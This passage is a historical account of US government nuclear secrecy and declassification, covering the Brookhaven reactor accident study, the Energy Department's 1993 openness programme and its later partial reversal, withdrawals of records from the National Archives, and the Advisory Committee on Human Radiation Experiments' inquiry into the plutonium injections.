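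The figures would probably not have changed the vote. Congress had passed the original act with the $7 billion estimate in front of it, and a larger number made government cover look more necessary, as Seaborg pointed out. But the figures might have changed the terms, which Congress did improve a year later on a point the AEC itself had raised. Under the 1965 law, victims still had to win their cases under state law, which could mean proving negligence. The 1966 amendments required plant owners to give up the defence that nobody had been negligent after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The AEC's 1968 rules defined this as a substantial release of radiation together with substantial harm, such as five people dead or in hospital within 30 days, or $5 million in total damage. Claimants still had to show that the accident had caused their injury. Owners also gave up the usual three-year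 time limit on claims, but only for the first ten years after an accident, and many cancers take longer than that to appear.

People living near proposed plants had the strongest claim to the study but benefited least from it, because they took part in licensing disputes without knowing the worst case, which the AEC and the industry's experts knew. In *The cult of the atom*, based on hundreds of information requests by the Union of Concerned Scientists, Ford treats such episodes as a cover-up by officials who silenced their own experts. That charge is only partly right for this study. Brookhaven removed the death estimate on its own initiative, and the AEC's staff argued openly with its scientists about the assumptions. But the commission did conceal the result, and Walker, who has more sympathy for its predicament, still calls the decision inept as well as ill-advised. By the time the papers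 came out, the AEC had licensed or was reviewing dozens of large reactors, but Congress could still take the figures into account when the liability law, which ran until 1977, next came up for renewal.

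## The Energy Department's 1993 Openness Initiative and its partial reversal

The AEC released the Brookhaven papers only under threat of a lawsuit. Twenty years later, the Department of Energy (DOE), which had inherited the AEC's files, began releasing secrets on its own initiative. On 7 December 1993 Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's first secretary of energy, told reporters that the United States had conducted 204 unannounced nuclear tests, and gave them figures for the country's plutonium. The DOE released millions more pages over the next four years. From 1998, Congress and several agencies reversed some of this declassification, sometimes for good reasons.

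### Why the DOE began releasing its secrets

In *Openness*, the speech that launched the programme, O'Leary (1993) said the DOE had kept many tests secret so that the Soviet Union would not be ready to monitor them. With the Cold War over, this secrecy no longer seemed worthwhile. O'Leary also hoped that other nuclear powers would publish their own figures. She argued that people who worked in the weapons plants or lived near them could not take part in decisions about the cleanup without knowing what was there.

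The DOE also had a more self-interested motive. In a 1992 survey about its cleanup programme, only Congress scored lower on public trust than the department's headquarters. In a guide to the openness programme, the Department of Energy (1997) wrote that without public trust its essential missions might end. According to Weeks's March 1998 progress report in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *Will O'Leary Legacy Last?*, this was a real possibility because both the Clinton administration and Congress had considered breaking up the department.

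In 1985, a task force under President Reagan had urged the DOE to release enough information for an informed debate on nuclear weapons. In 1991 a group of historians and political scientists complained about overclassification, and in August 1992 the department's own classification office concluded that it could declassify a great deal. O'Leary acted on that conclusion despite opposition inside the department.

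### What the DOE disclosed

O'Leary said the United States had conducted 925 nuclear tests, 204 of them in secret. Outsiders who followed the subject had guessed that there were about half as many secret tests. The secret tests took place underground between 1963 and 1990, and 36 of them accidentally released radioactive material into the air, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Energy Dept. releases formerly secret records* (1993).

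She also disclosed that the DOE and its predecessors had produced about 89 tonnes of plutonium for weapons between 1945 and 1988, and that 33.5 tonnes were now held at sites in six states. She warned that the second figure might change as the cleanup turned up more. Another release gave the total amount of mercury used at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which had needed huge quantities to enrich lithium for weapons. People already knew that the plant had lost some 750,000 pounds of mercury, much of it into a local creek. (O'Leary said "tons", but the department's later guide gives pounds.) Without the total, investigators could not properly check the estimate of losses by comparing what the plant had received with what remained.

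The DOE released about 80 percent of its classified information on inertial confinement fusion, in which lasers or other beams squeeze a fuel pellet until it fuses. It withheld the rest for fear of helping someone build a weapon. Edward Teller, co-inventor of the hydrogen bomb, had written to O'Leary several times to ask for the release.

On 27 June 1994 O'Leary disclosed the total American production of weapons-grade uranium and confirmed that the country had tested a bomb made from reactor-grade plutonium, as *Chemical and Engineering News* reported in *New details on nuclear weapons program bared*. The announcement also covered more nuclear tests and radiation experiments on people dating to the 1920s. In December 1994 the DOE published a list of all American tests. Russia replied in July 1996 with a list of 715 Soviet tests in nearly the same format.

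O'Leary's successor, Federico Peña, continued the programme. The Department of Energy's *Openness Press Conference Fact Sheets* (1997), issued on 22 December, announced the online release of 270,000 pages from Hanford, including a 1953 report on unexpectedly high levels of radioactive particles beyond the site's boundary. A 1962 document discussed building an artificial lake to hold contaminated water from the reactors and concluded that discharging it straight into the Columbia River was cheaper. The department also disclosed the exact explosive power of 11 tests from the 1960s, three of which had leaked.

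### Which disclosures were about hazards

Much of the released information had little to do with public hazards. The uranium total, the reactor-grade bomb test and the size of the plutonium stock mainly helped people who negotiate arms agreements or try to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The bomb test mattered to them because it showed that plutonium from an ordinary power station might be usable in a weapon. People living near test sites learned more from the list of leaks.

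Even the figures that seemed most useful to neighbours could be too coarse for estimating their exposure. At Hanford, iodine-131 escaped when workers dissolved used reactor fuel to extract plutonium, so plutonium output in a given year can help estimate that year's releases. A total for 1945 to 1988 can't be used to work out how much iodine-131 a child drank in 1945. O'Leary acknowledged that year-by-year production figures for the two plutonium sites would help workers and residents understand their exposure, but listed them among the information she was not yet ready to release.

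Declassifying information for arms control could also allow the release of information about hazards. The DOE explained in 1997 that many of the Hanford documents had been secret because a reader could have used them to estimate how much plutonium the site made. Once the department had declassified that amount, it could release documents on river contamination and airborne particles. Similarly, the explosive yield of a nuclear test is useful to military planners and is also an input to models that estimate fallout.

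Some of the most useful hazard information had never been classified. Tara O'Toole, who headed the DOE's environment and safety office, had sent some 60 people to more than 60 sites to examine the condition of used reactor fuel. Individual sites had made their own assessments, but O'Leary could find no record that anybody had combined them. The department's own leaders therefore learned something new from the December 1993 report on that fuel. Similarly, few of the records about the human experiments were secret.

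Outside experts examined only some of these subjects. In December 1993 O'Leary said she had asked an ethicist to go through the records of 18 people whom doctors had injected with plutonium, and the president appointed the Advisory Committee soon afterwards. At Hanford, an independent panel chaired by the radiation scientist John Till was already directing a study of past doses, and the declassified production records were directly relevant to its work. O'Leary announced no outside review of the 36 leaking tests. The Reporters Committee wrote that the leaks had apparently done no lasting damage, a claim that an outside reviewer should check. O'Leary also released figures for the mercury and for the plutonium stocks, but left others to work out how to use them.

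The DOE set up 12 local advisory boards around its sites, with members from councils, tribes, unions and environmental groups. They could advise on cleanup priorities and budgets. Because the department made the final decisions and the boards dealt mainly with the sites' future, they were a poor substitute for a review of past releases.

### Deciding what to classify and finding the papers

A reviewer can release a document only if the department's rules no longer treat its contents as secret, so the DOE had to change the rules before it could clear many of the papers. In March 1995 O'Leary started the Fundamental Classification Policy Review, in which about 60 technical and policy experts reviewed every kind of nuclear secret to judge whether it still needed protection. They recommended more than 300 changes. Some of these needed the Pentagon's agreement, and the two departments did not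 announce a joint decision until December 1997.

The review group also wanted to end the rule that makes Restricted Data secret from the moment it exists. Under its proposal, the information would be secret only if an official decided to classify it. The change could not take full effect without an amendment to the Atomic Energy Act, and the rule is still in force. In December 1997, the DOE did issue a regulation that forbids classifying information that concerns only the environment, health or safety. It chose a regulation partly because a later secretary would have to consult the public before weakening it.

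The DOE held public meetings around the country to ask which papers people wanted first, and it ran a telephone hotline. Its OpenNet database listed more than 275,000 documents by early 1997, though most entries then gave only a description of the document and an address for requesting it. A separate database on the human experiments let people search the full text of over 250,000 pages, from which staff had removed patients' names.

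According to Weeks, the department reviewed more than 11 million pages between 1994 and 1996 and created about 2.6 million new classified ones. In fiscal year 1996 it reviewed 6.2 million pages and declassified 3.5 million of them or confirmed that they were not secret. That was a great improvement, but at that pace, reviewing the estimated 280 million classified pages would have taken 45 years.

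### What outside advisers found still wrong

The National Academies committee that estimated in 1995 how long this backlog would take to review supported O'Leary's aims but thought the DOE had the burden of proof backwards. It argued that officials who wanted to classify something should have to justify doing so, and should weigh the public benefit of releasing it against the harm. In principle the department no longer treated information on health, safety or the environment as secret, but the committee noted that much of it was still hard to get because the same documents could also contain classified information.

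The committee thought releasing papers in bulk was too dangerous, though it would have been quicker. It proposed that reviewers start with whatever the public most wanted, and that the DOE publish an index of titles, authors and dates. Experience at Hanford supported the idea of an index, since even a list of the titles of classified documents had greatly helped the people reconstructing doses find what they needed.

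Two years later an advisory panel under the lawyer Richard Meserve found that locating records was a bigger problem than secrecy. Meserve, Albright and colleagues (1997) put the DOE's total holdings at roughly 6.75 billion pages, of which about 5 percent were classified. In many cases the department did not know what it had or where to find it. Contractors and laboratories held most of the files, and the inventories described whole groups of records without listing individual documents. At one field office, finding a document by its title cost about $200, while a search for everything on a general topic could cost nearly $14,000.

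In a lawsuit over Rocky Flats, a weapons plant near Denver, the plaintiffs alleged damage from radioactive releases and asked for documents on nuclear material the plant could not account for. In December 1995 the DOE estimated that it would have to review 11,000 pages. By February the estimate was 670,000, and the plant's contractor had also found 1,500 reels of microfilm. The department doubled its reviewers on the case from 14 to 28, but it still missed the deadline and was held in contempt. The plaintiffs eventually agreed that the review, which cost millions of dollars, was largely wasted effort because little useful information was left once reviewers had removed the secrets.

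Money was short in any case. The panel reported that the number of headquarters staff authorised to declassify Restricted Data had fallen from 35 to 26. Weeks put the whole declassification staff at 87, down from about 130 in 1993. Headquarters could order a field office to review its files, but the office had to pay for the work with money budgeted for other things.

Some officials also did not want to cooperate. Several sites resisted sharing lists of their radiation experiment files, even with headquarters. In September 1997 the DOE refused a congressional request for the uncut journals of Glenn Seaborg, the AEC chairman whose two-page letter had taken the place of the Brookhaven study. Officials had cleared the journals when Seaborg left office, but the department took them back in the 1980s and made cuts in about a thousand sections.

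### The security case against rapid release

O'Leary's critics in Congress charged that she had filled the department with anti-nuclear activists. They had a better argument for keeping old weapon designs secret. Obsolete American designs were of little use to the Soviet Union during the Cold War because it had good designs of its own, but a country or terrorist group trying to build its first bomb might well prefer an obsolete design because it is simpler. Both the National Academies and Meserve's panel accepted this argument while supporting more openness.

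The panel gave an example from Iraq. In June 1991 international inspectors saw trucks leaving a military site near Fallujah. They followed until warning shots stopped them, and photographed magnets 12 feet across. Iraq was enriching uranium with an electromagnetic method that the Manhattan Project had used for the Hiroshima bomb and that the nuclear powers had long since abandoned. Its engineers had started from the American design of the 1940s and returned to it where their attempts to improve key parts failed. Iraq chose this method in the early 1980s, so O'Leary's releases had nothing to do with it, but the case shows that an old technique can remain useful for decades.

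Agencies had also released nuclear weapons information by mistake. Under Clinton's 1995 order on automatic declassification, they were opening old files in bulk, and some of their reviewers did not recognise nuclear secrets. The Department of Energy (1999) reported to Congress on 948,000 pages that other agencies had already declassified. It found documents containing Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data, totalling about 14,890 pages. Some contained information on weapon design, others on where the United States had stored or deployed weapons. The mistakes are hard to excuse because many of the documents were correctly marked.

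This first count probably overstates how much secret material was exposed, because it seems to include every page of the affected documents. The Department of Energy's *Second Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (1999) counts the classified pages separately. In an audit of some 52 million pages, the department found 25 affected documents totalling about 560 pages, of which about 40 were classified.

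The reports contain little evidence that anyone had exploited the mistakes. The first report identified only one case with compelling evidence that a researcher had obtained and used the information, which concerned weapons deployed in a foreign country in the early 1950s. The second report found no direct evidence of use. This is only mildly reassuring, because someone copying a page for a foreign weapons programme would be unlikely to have told the archivists.

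The DOE made none of the mistakes described in these two reports. It had released its own secrets one subject at a time, after specialists had considered each. Security was therefore a good reason not to open other agencies' files without reading them first, but a much weaker reason to oppose the releases O'Leary had announced.

### The page-by-page laws of 1998 and 1999

Congress responded to the risk with a clause in the defence authorisation act that took effect on 17 October 1998. The clause, *Protection Against Inadvertent Release of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (1998), bars agencies from declassifying old records until they have checked them page by page for nuclear weapons information. The only exception is for groups of records "highly unlikely" to contain any, and agencies could not use it at first because the DOE and the National Archives had yet to submit a plan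 for identifying such groups. The legislators wrote that they did not mean to slow declassification, but advocates of openness expected the clause to stop automatic declassification for several months.

A second law, in 1999, extended the checks to records that agencies had already opened. The two laws became known as the Kyl-Lott amendments, after Senators Jon Kyl and Trent Lott. The DOE had 15 reviewers auditing other agencies' work at the National Archives in January 1999 and 44 by November, half the size of its entire declassification staff about a year earlier. The audits caught mistakes and stopped the release of about 2,250 documents in the first year. They also occupied reviewers with scarce expertise who could have worked on opening the department's own papers.

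The rate at which the checks found classified pages changed greatly over time. The Department of Energy's fourth report covered 28 million further pages and identified 60 as classified, or about two per million. Its twelfth identified 574 among 1.28 million, or about 450 per million. By August 2006, according to *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info* (Aftergood, 2006), the department was finding 736 among 465,000, or nearly 1,600 per million.

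The most likely explanation is that the auditors first surveyed large collections quickly and later read the suspicious ones closely. If so, the law was right to allow exceptions for records unlikely to hold secrets, and reading everything would have been very wasteful. Many of the secrets were also minor. In the nineteenth report, from November 2005, the most common finding was the location of old weapons depots, though some pages concerned weapon design (Aftergood 2006).

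### Records withdrawn after September 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government delayed or ended some declassification projects. A significant portion of the many thousands of records on human radiation experiments, which had been online since the mid-1990s, disappeared from the web and from public access altogether. These records were among those most clearly about harm to individuals, and few had ever been classified. In 1997 copies had existed in several other places, including the department's reading rooms, a document centre in Las Vegas and the Advisory Committee's own collection at the National Archives. Researchers may therefore have lost convenient access more often than the evidence itself, but people looking for a relative's name would have noticed the change.

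Meanwhile other agencies were quietly removing papers from the National Archives. The CIA and the Air Force had classified agreements with the archives about the removals. In December 2005 the researcher Matthew Aid wrote to the archives to complain, and soon sent 15 examples of historical records missing from the shelves. Once the programme became public, the Archivist of the United States, Allen Weinstein, stopped all such removals until auditors had examined them, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University.

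The Information Security Oversight Office's *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006) found ten separate efforts since 1995, which had removed at least 25,315 records from public access. The auditors judged a sample of 1,353 and found that 64 percent met the standards for secrecy, 24 percent clearly did not, and 12 percent were questionable. The results varied greatly between agencies.

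| Who withdrew the records, and from where | Records withdrawn | Sampled | Proper | Questionable | Improper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force, various files | 17,702 | 403 | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| CIA, State Department intelligence files | 3,147 | 427 | 50% | 18% | 32% |
| Archives staff, Kennedy Library | 816 | 251 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| CIA, files a researcher had put online | 254 | 138 | 78% | 9% | 13% |
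| Federal Emergency Management Agency, Eisenhower Library | 134 | 134 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| DOE referrals, Bush Library and other CIA withdrawals | 3,262 | none | – | – | – |

The overall figures describe the sample, which underrepresented the Air Force's records. Weighting each result by the number of records withdrawn gives a somewhat better picture. About 71 percent of the records in the sampled efforts were withdrawn properly and 17 percent questionably, while 12 percent, or some 2,600 records, plainly should have stayed open.

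The test for a "proper" withdrawal was also easy to pass. A record counted as proper if any of its information still met the standard for classification, even if the agency could have blacked out a line and released the rest. Many of the CIA's cases qualified only because an official's name was on the list of recipients. At the Kennedy Library, the auditors approved of 98 percent of the withdrawals they sampled, but by then agencies had returned 423 of the 816 records in whole or in part and closed only 43 completely. The worst conduct was in the State Department files, where the CIA removed papers it knew to be unclassified to hide which of the others concerned it.

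It is hard to tell how much of the withdrawn material concerned hazards. The Air Force was mainly protecting intelligence sources, though it set aside 2,263 documents for the DOE to examine. The Information Security Oversight Office's audit, *Withdrawal of Records from Public Access at the National Archives* (2006), did not assess the department's own withdrawals of nuclear weapons information, because those fell under a separate law and went to Congress in separate reports. According to a footnote, it also excluded a programme that re-examined unclassified archives after 2001 for anything useful to terrorists. The audit's finding that most withdrawals were proper therefore can't be extended to the records on human experiments.

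The agencies accepted new rules that required them to tell the public when they withdrew records and how many. Weinstein said they would withdraw records rarely, and only if continued access threatened serious harm.

### A new label for reactor accident records

The DOE could also withhold records without classifying them. The environmental group Keep Yellowstone Nuclear Free used the Freedom of Information Act to request safety records on the Advanced Test Reactor, a government research reactor in Idaho. The department refused, the group sued, and in 2009 a federal court ruled that none of the exemptions the department had claimed applied. The DOE then marked parts of the same records as unclassified controlled nuclear information. It admitted that it had not treated these records that way before and had not done so with any information on the reactor since 1992. The label brought the material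 under a secrecy provision of the Atomic Energy Act, so the court's ruling no longer applied to it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Controls on Unclassified Info Invoked to Evade FOIA* (2010) is less critical of the department than its title suggests. It points out that the withheld passages described severe accident scenarios and the locations of vital safety systems, which could help a saboteur, and finds no specific reason to doubt the department's good faith. The group accepted the redactions, settled the case and received about 1,100 pages on the reactor's safety.

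Still, an agency has a great advantage over a requester if it can choose a new ground for refusal after losing in court. The 1997 classification review had proposed limiting this label to the physical security of nuclear sites, which would have reduced its use by 80 percent. The Idaho papers might still have qualified, because their passages on how an accident could unfold are useful to both saboteurs and safety reviewers. An outside expert with a security clearance could have read them without publishing them. The settlement gave the group most of what it wanted but did not provide for such a reviewer.

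### Staff and backlog in 2025 and 2026

The number of pages now awaiting declassification across the government is unknown, and the number of new secrets is uncertain. The last usable count is from 2017, when agencies reported 58,501 original decisions to classify information and 49 million derivative ones, in which an official repeats existing secrets in a new document. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, the figures agencies supplied after that were too inconsistent to publish.

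The size of the workforce is better documented. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) counts the equivalent of 1,384 full-time staff whose main job is declassification. Of these, 539 work on Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requests, 390 on automatic declassification, 97 on mandatory reviews, and 23 on cases before the appeals panel. If all 1,384 worked only on reading the DOE's 1995 classified holdings, using the methods of that time, they would need six and a half years. They also have to clear their share of the record backlog of FOIA requests.

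The 1998 law on page-by-page checks is still in force, according to PolicyRisk's reprint of the current code, *Title 10 Armed Forces*. The National Archives still can't declassify most other agencies' papers, even those it has stored for decades, and has to send them back for review. The White House began work on new classification rules in 2022 but had not issued any by the end of the 2024 fiscal year. LLRX proposed a cheaper reform, which would make agencies follow the appeals panel's past decisions so that requesters would not have to win the same argument again for each document.

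Officials now hope software will do more of the reading. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) describes tools the CIA demonstrated at its headquarters and a university laboratory's tests of AI models on real government records. As early as 1994, Congress set up a DOE project to develop a program that could do the first of the two readings each sensitive document required, leaving the second to a person. Much of the government's classified information was still on paper in 2025, so someone will have to scan it before software can read it.

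## The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments

Between April 1945 and July 1947, researchers in the atomic bomb programme injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium. Nobody expected the injections to benefit the patients. The researchers wanted to be able to estimate how much plutonium had stayed in the bodies of workers who handled it in the bomb plants from the amount in their urine and faeces. According to the Nuclear Museum, the injections took place at hospitals in Rochester, Oak Ridge, Chicago and San Francisco.

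Reports of the injections appeared in 1976, 1981 and again in 1986, when a congressional subcommittee described them in some detail. But the government did not appoint an inquiry until January 1994, two months after the reporter Eileen Welsome named patients in the *Albuquerque Tribune*. That inquiry, ACHRE, reviewed 30 years of radiation research on people.

### How the injections became public

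For two decades the AEC shared the results with only a small group. In 1950 Wright Langham of Los Alamos and the Rochester doctors wrote a full report, which the agency classified as Confidential even though safety procedures for plutonium workers came to be based on its data. ACHRE found that the public could not get the report until 1971, when the researcher Patricia Durbin persuaded officials to downgrade it to "Official Use Only". The downgrade allowed officials to give the report to people who asked for it, though it was still not published.

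In 1973 the AEC arranged follow-up studies of the patients and hid the purpose from two who were still alive. Officials falsely told one patient's doctor and the relatives of patients who had died that the studies concerned past medical treatment. In 1974 the agency investigated its own conduct and interviewed the doctors who had run the experiments. Much of what historians know about the injections comes from those interviews.

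*Markey Releases Report on Three Decades of Radiation Experiments on U.S. Citizens* (House Subcommittee on Energy Conservation and Power, 1986) covered 31 experiments on about 695 people. The subcommittee's staff already had the main facts about the 18 patients injected with plutonium. Doctors had expected all of them to die within ten years, but seven lived longer, five of them for more than 20 years. The AEC's own investigators had concluded that the patients did not give informed consent, since even the word "plutonium" was classified during the war. The survivors did not learn what was in the injections until 1974.

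Edward Markey, the subcommittee's chairman, asked the secretary of energy to find the subjects of all these experiments, examine their health and compensate them. Markey wanted a plan within about three weeks. No inquiry followed, and the hearings attracted little attention.

### What changed in 1993

New facts explain very little of the difference. In December 1993, O'Leary said the known experiments had involved 600 to 800 people, according to an article posted by the physicians' group IPPNW (2023). The subcommittee had published almost the same number seven years earlier.

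Official papers had identified the patients by labels such as CAL-1, for the first patient injected in California. Welsome's articles named people whose relatives were still alive, which probably made it much harder to treat the injections as an old technical matter.

The articles also appeared when the department was already looking for secrets to release. Spicer, in *Fallout from Government-Sponsored Radiation Research*, finds it curious that experiments almost ignored in 1986 caused such a stir in 1993, and attributes the reaction to O'Leary's review of nuclear secrecy. In November an aide, Dan Reicher, warned O'Leary that the series was coming, and the department added the experiments to the subjects of its December announcement. Officials expected the experiments to be a small part of the announcement.

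On 28 December O'Leary, the head of the DOE, publicly asked the president and Congress to consider compensation. A congressman had made the same demand of the department in 1986. The DOE had opened a telephone line with three staff, expecting a few dozen calls a day. More than 2,000 people called in the first week, and by early January there were 6,000 to 10,000 calls a day. Many callers thought they might have a connection with an experiment but had none. By the end of January, the Defense Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs, NASA, the CIA and the Department of Health and Human Services had started searching their own files.

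The names and O'Leary's response both mattered, and nobody can say what effect either would have had alone. But the fate of the 1986 report suggests that evidence can go unused, even after a congressional committee publishes it, if the responsible agency doesn't want to act on it.

### The committee's members, task and powers

President Clinton appointed the committee on 15 January 1994. Its 14 members were all private citizens. Thirteen were specialists in fields such as bioethics, radiation medicine, epidemiology, history and law. The other, Lois Norris, was a retired bank officer from Omaha who represented the general public. Ruth Faden, a professor of biomedical ethics at Johns Hopkins University, chaired the committee.

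Clinton asked the committee to determine which ethical and scientific standards applied to the experiments and whether the researchers had met them. The committee also had to review 13 occasions on which the government had deliberately released radioactive material into the environment. The period under review ran from 1944, when researchers planned the first experiment of interest, to 30 May 1974, when the government issued general rules for research on people.

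The committee's legal powers were weak. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 12891* (1994) told agency heads to supply whatever information the committee needed, "to the extent permitted by law", but gave it no power to subpoena papers or witnesses. The order also created no rights that anyone could enforce in court. The committee could only recommend that an agency contact a former subject who needed medical attention. It could not pay or discipline anyone, or declassify documents itself.

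The committee's charter described its duties as "solely advisory". The committee reported to a group made up of the attorney general, the budget director and the heads of six agencies, several of which had sponsored the experiments or inherited responsibility for them. The Department of Energy funded the committee, at a cost the charter estimated at $3 million a year. The committee needed the group's agreement to investigate in depth any experiment conducted after May 1974.

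### Looking for the records

The agencies were originally supposed to find the relevant papers and hand them over. This plan failed almost at once because nobody in the agencies remembered what programmes had existed or who had run them. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *Final Report* describes files scattered among repositories around the country, often with almost no description of their contents. Some of the agency histories and indexes that might have guided a searcher were also classified.

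The committee's staff therefore joined the search. They began with the papers the DOE had assembled for Markey's subcommittee in the 1980s and found that even these lacked basic information. The Department of Health and Human Services, the largest sponsor of research on people, had legally thrown out its files on decades-old experiments. Its surviving summaries sometimes did not make clear whether the subjects were people or animals. Other agencies had lost or destroyed important collections.

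Some searches went better. The Defense Nuclear Agency released parts of its more than 500 internal histories, most of which only people with security clearances had been able to read. The staff found a copy of an important 1954 Army research policy in a Nobel laureate's papers at Yale University. They also worked with the DOE to reassemble the minutes of the AEC's main medical advisory committee. The DOE's *Building Public Trust* reports that agencies declassified about 7,000 documents especially for the project. The Advisory Committee eventually sent more than a million pages to the National Archives.

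The committee also held 16 public meetings of two or three days each between April 1994 and July 1995, and small groups of members held further sessions in Cincinnati, Knoxville, Santa Fe and Spokane. More than 200 witnesses testified, including relatives of the plutonium patients, soldiers who had been at bomb tests, Navajo uranium miners and people from the Marshall Islands, where fallout from a hydrogen bomb had landed in 1954. The staff separately interviewed eminent physicians about how doctors had treated research subjects in the 1940s and 1950s.

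The staff wrote short descriptions of almost 4,000 experiments for a database. In most cases they could not find out who the subjects were or how much radiation those people had received. The committee therefore chose eight topics for detailed study, including the plutonium injections, research on children and prisoners, whole-body irradiation of cancer patients, and deliberate releases. It also included the miners and the Marshall Islanders, whom government scientists had observed without controlling their exposure. Many of these people believed that they had been experimental subjects, and the committee decided that the risk to them mattered more than whether the research met the definition of an experiment.

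### Judging the past by its own standards and today's

A doctor who injected a patient in 1945 could not have broken a rule written in 1974. To avoid condemning people merely for living earlier, the committee used three kinds of standard, which ACHRE sets out in its guide to the report:

- basic ethical principles that apply in any period, such as not deceiving people and not using them merely as a means;
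- the policies of government agencies at the time;
- rules of professional ethics that were widely accepted at the time.

Agency policy is little help in judging the plutonium injections. The AEC's general manager, Carroll Wilson, first required evidence of patients' consent in April 1947, after doctors had injected 17 of the 18 patients. The last patient, Elmer Allen, was injected that July. As the new rule required, two physicians certified that they had explained the experiment to him and that he had agreed. But the AEC later told Allen's doctor that Allen had received treatment, so the committee doubted that Allen knew the injection could not help him.

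Professional custom is not much clearer. Doctors of the period often experimented on patients without telling them, and a 1946 letter described injecting the California patients without their knowledge as close to "the normal experimental method in the hospital." The committee accepted that society then let doctors decide a great deal for their patients. But it argued that, even in 1945, this authority covered only decisions made for the patient's own medical good and did not entitle doctors to use patients in research that could not help them.

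The case against the injections therefore rests mainly on basic principles. The committee found that the researchers had used people as mere means and had deceived them, and that neither national security nor worker safety justified this. The researchers might have had to keep the name of the metal secret, but they did not have to hide that the injection was an experiment. One Chicago investigator recalled telling patients that the substance "was not necessarily for the benefit of the patients but might help other people." ACHRE considered even this misleading, since "not necessarily" implies that the patients might benefit. It also noted that people had written to the AEC to volunteer for radiation experiments, so the researchers could probably have found willing subjects.

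All but one member accepted this account of the evidence. They praised the aims of the research and wrote that its results still protect nuclear workers. They also credited the researchers with some efforts to limit the danger. The Chicago doctors, who used the highest doses, chose only dying patients. Elsewhere, some patients were only chronically ill and doctors had misdiagnosed others, so people whom the researchers expected to die soon lived long enough to risk cancer from the plutonium.

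Before 1994, most scholars assumed that federal agencies had hardly any rules on human research until the mid-1960s. In its document search, the committee found AEC requirements from 1947 and Defense Department requirements from 1953, which made it harder to excuse officials by saying that nobody at the time had thought about consent.

### What the committee found about harm

Most of the nearly 4,000 experiments were tracer studies. In these, a doctor gave the subject a small amount of a radioactive substance and followed it through the body with a detector, for example to see how the gut absorbs iron. The committee concluded that the doses were probably similar to those in research today and that most of these studies harmed nobody. Since it lacked the details of most experiments, it checked these conclusions against the files of hospital committees that had approved uses of the AEC's radioactive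 materials. The files are reasonable evidence about normal practice, but this check could easily miss an unusual experiment.

Children given iodine-131 were the main exception among the tracer studies. The committee classed an experiment as more than minimal risk if the average risk was at least one extra case of cancer per 1,000 subjects. About 500 children took part in iodine experiments that met this threshold. Combining the estimates for each experiment, the committee expected 1.3 extra cases of thyroid cancer among them, or about 2.6 per 1,000.

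If each child's risk is small and independent of the others', an expected 1.3 extra cases still leaves about a 27 percent chance, e^(−1.3), that there were none. Doctors cure more than 90 percent of thyroid cancers, so the expected number of deaths is at most about 0.13. The committee thought it unlikely that the iodine had killed anyone, but said that nobody today would consider such a risk acceptable in research that could not help the child.

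The true total for children is probably higher, because the committee could assess only some of the research. It identified 81 paediatric radiation studies and examined the 21 that were federally funded and offered the children no treatment. It thought these were a small part of all the studies researchers had probably carried out.

The committee was less sure about several other experiments. Researchers had linked radioactive iron given to pregnant women to a possible increase in cancer among their children, but there were few cases and the doses were uncertain. At Rochester, doctors injected six patients with uranium to find the lowest dose that would damage the kidneys, and reported that the sixth patient had reached it. At least three of the 11 people injected with uranium in Boston in the 1950s had kidney damage when they died. One was an unconscious accident victim whom nobody identified.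 The committee could not tell whether the plutonium had physically harmed anyone.

Uranium miners suffered by far the greatest harm of any group in the inquiry, though a stricter definition of "experiment" would have excluded them. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report* attributes at least several hundred lung cancer deaths to radon gas in poorly ventilated mines. Government scientists were studying the miners at the time, and officials knew the radon levels were hazardous, but the government neither required ventilation nor adequately warned the men.

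The committee also found that research in this period helped doctors develop radioactive iodine to treat thyroid cancer, radioactive phosphorus to treat a blood disease, and scans to locate tumours. It made no similar finding about the military value of the deliberate releases, because its members knew medicine but not defence. That was honest, but it means a reader can't tell from the report whether the releases were worth their small risk.

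### Lawsuits, bad publicity and secret rules

The AEC hid the plutonium injections mainly to avoid bad publicity and lawsuits, rather than to keep information from foreign enemies. In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, a senior doctor in the bomb programme, recommended declassifying a report on two of the patients because he thought it revealed nothing that the rules protected. Two months later, an AEC declassification officer refused, writing that the report's cold scientific tone would make a very poor impression on the public and that, without documents proving consent, the government was open to a "devastating lawsuit".

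Scientists asked again that July for the reports to be released. Officials at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, believed that releasing them would not harm the country. The AEC still refused, on the grounds that the researchers had given the substance for reasons other than treatment.

The AEC's new rules on consent, set out in Wilson's letters of April and November 1947, required a reasonable hope that the patient would benefit and proof of consent. The AEC's medical advisers also used these conditions to decide which of the old experiments it could declassify. Experiments that had not met them would stay secret, which protected the people who had broken rules meant to protect patients.

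The committee found no evidence that the AEC wrote its 1947 requirements into research contracts or routinely sent them to the doctors who used its radioactive materials. In February 1953, Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson issued a Top Secret memorandum adopting the Nuremberg Code for research on atomic, biological and chemical warfare. The code, which came out of the trial of Nazi doctors, requires subjects to consent freely. The Army issued an unclassified version of the memorandum in June, but the committee could not determine why researchers applied the requirements to some experiments and not others.

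The AEC denied that it sponsored human experiments, while its isotopes division advertised their success. Researchers who collected the bones of stillborn infants to measure fallout used a cover story, reasoning that it was partly true and so did not actively deceive anyone. Fear of lawsuits could also prevent medical follow-up. In the 1960s and early 1970s, researchers X-rayed the testicles of 131 prisoners in Oregon and Washington State. Markey's subcommittee found that in 1976 the AEC's successor agency dropped its plans to check the men's health, because a federal prosecutor had asked it to after several of them sued.

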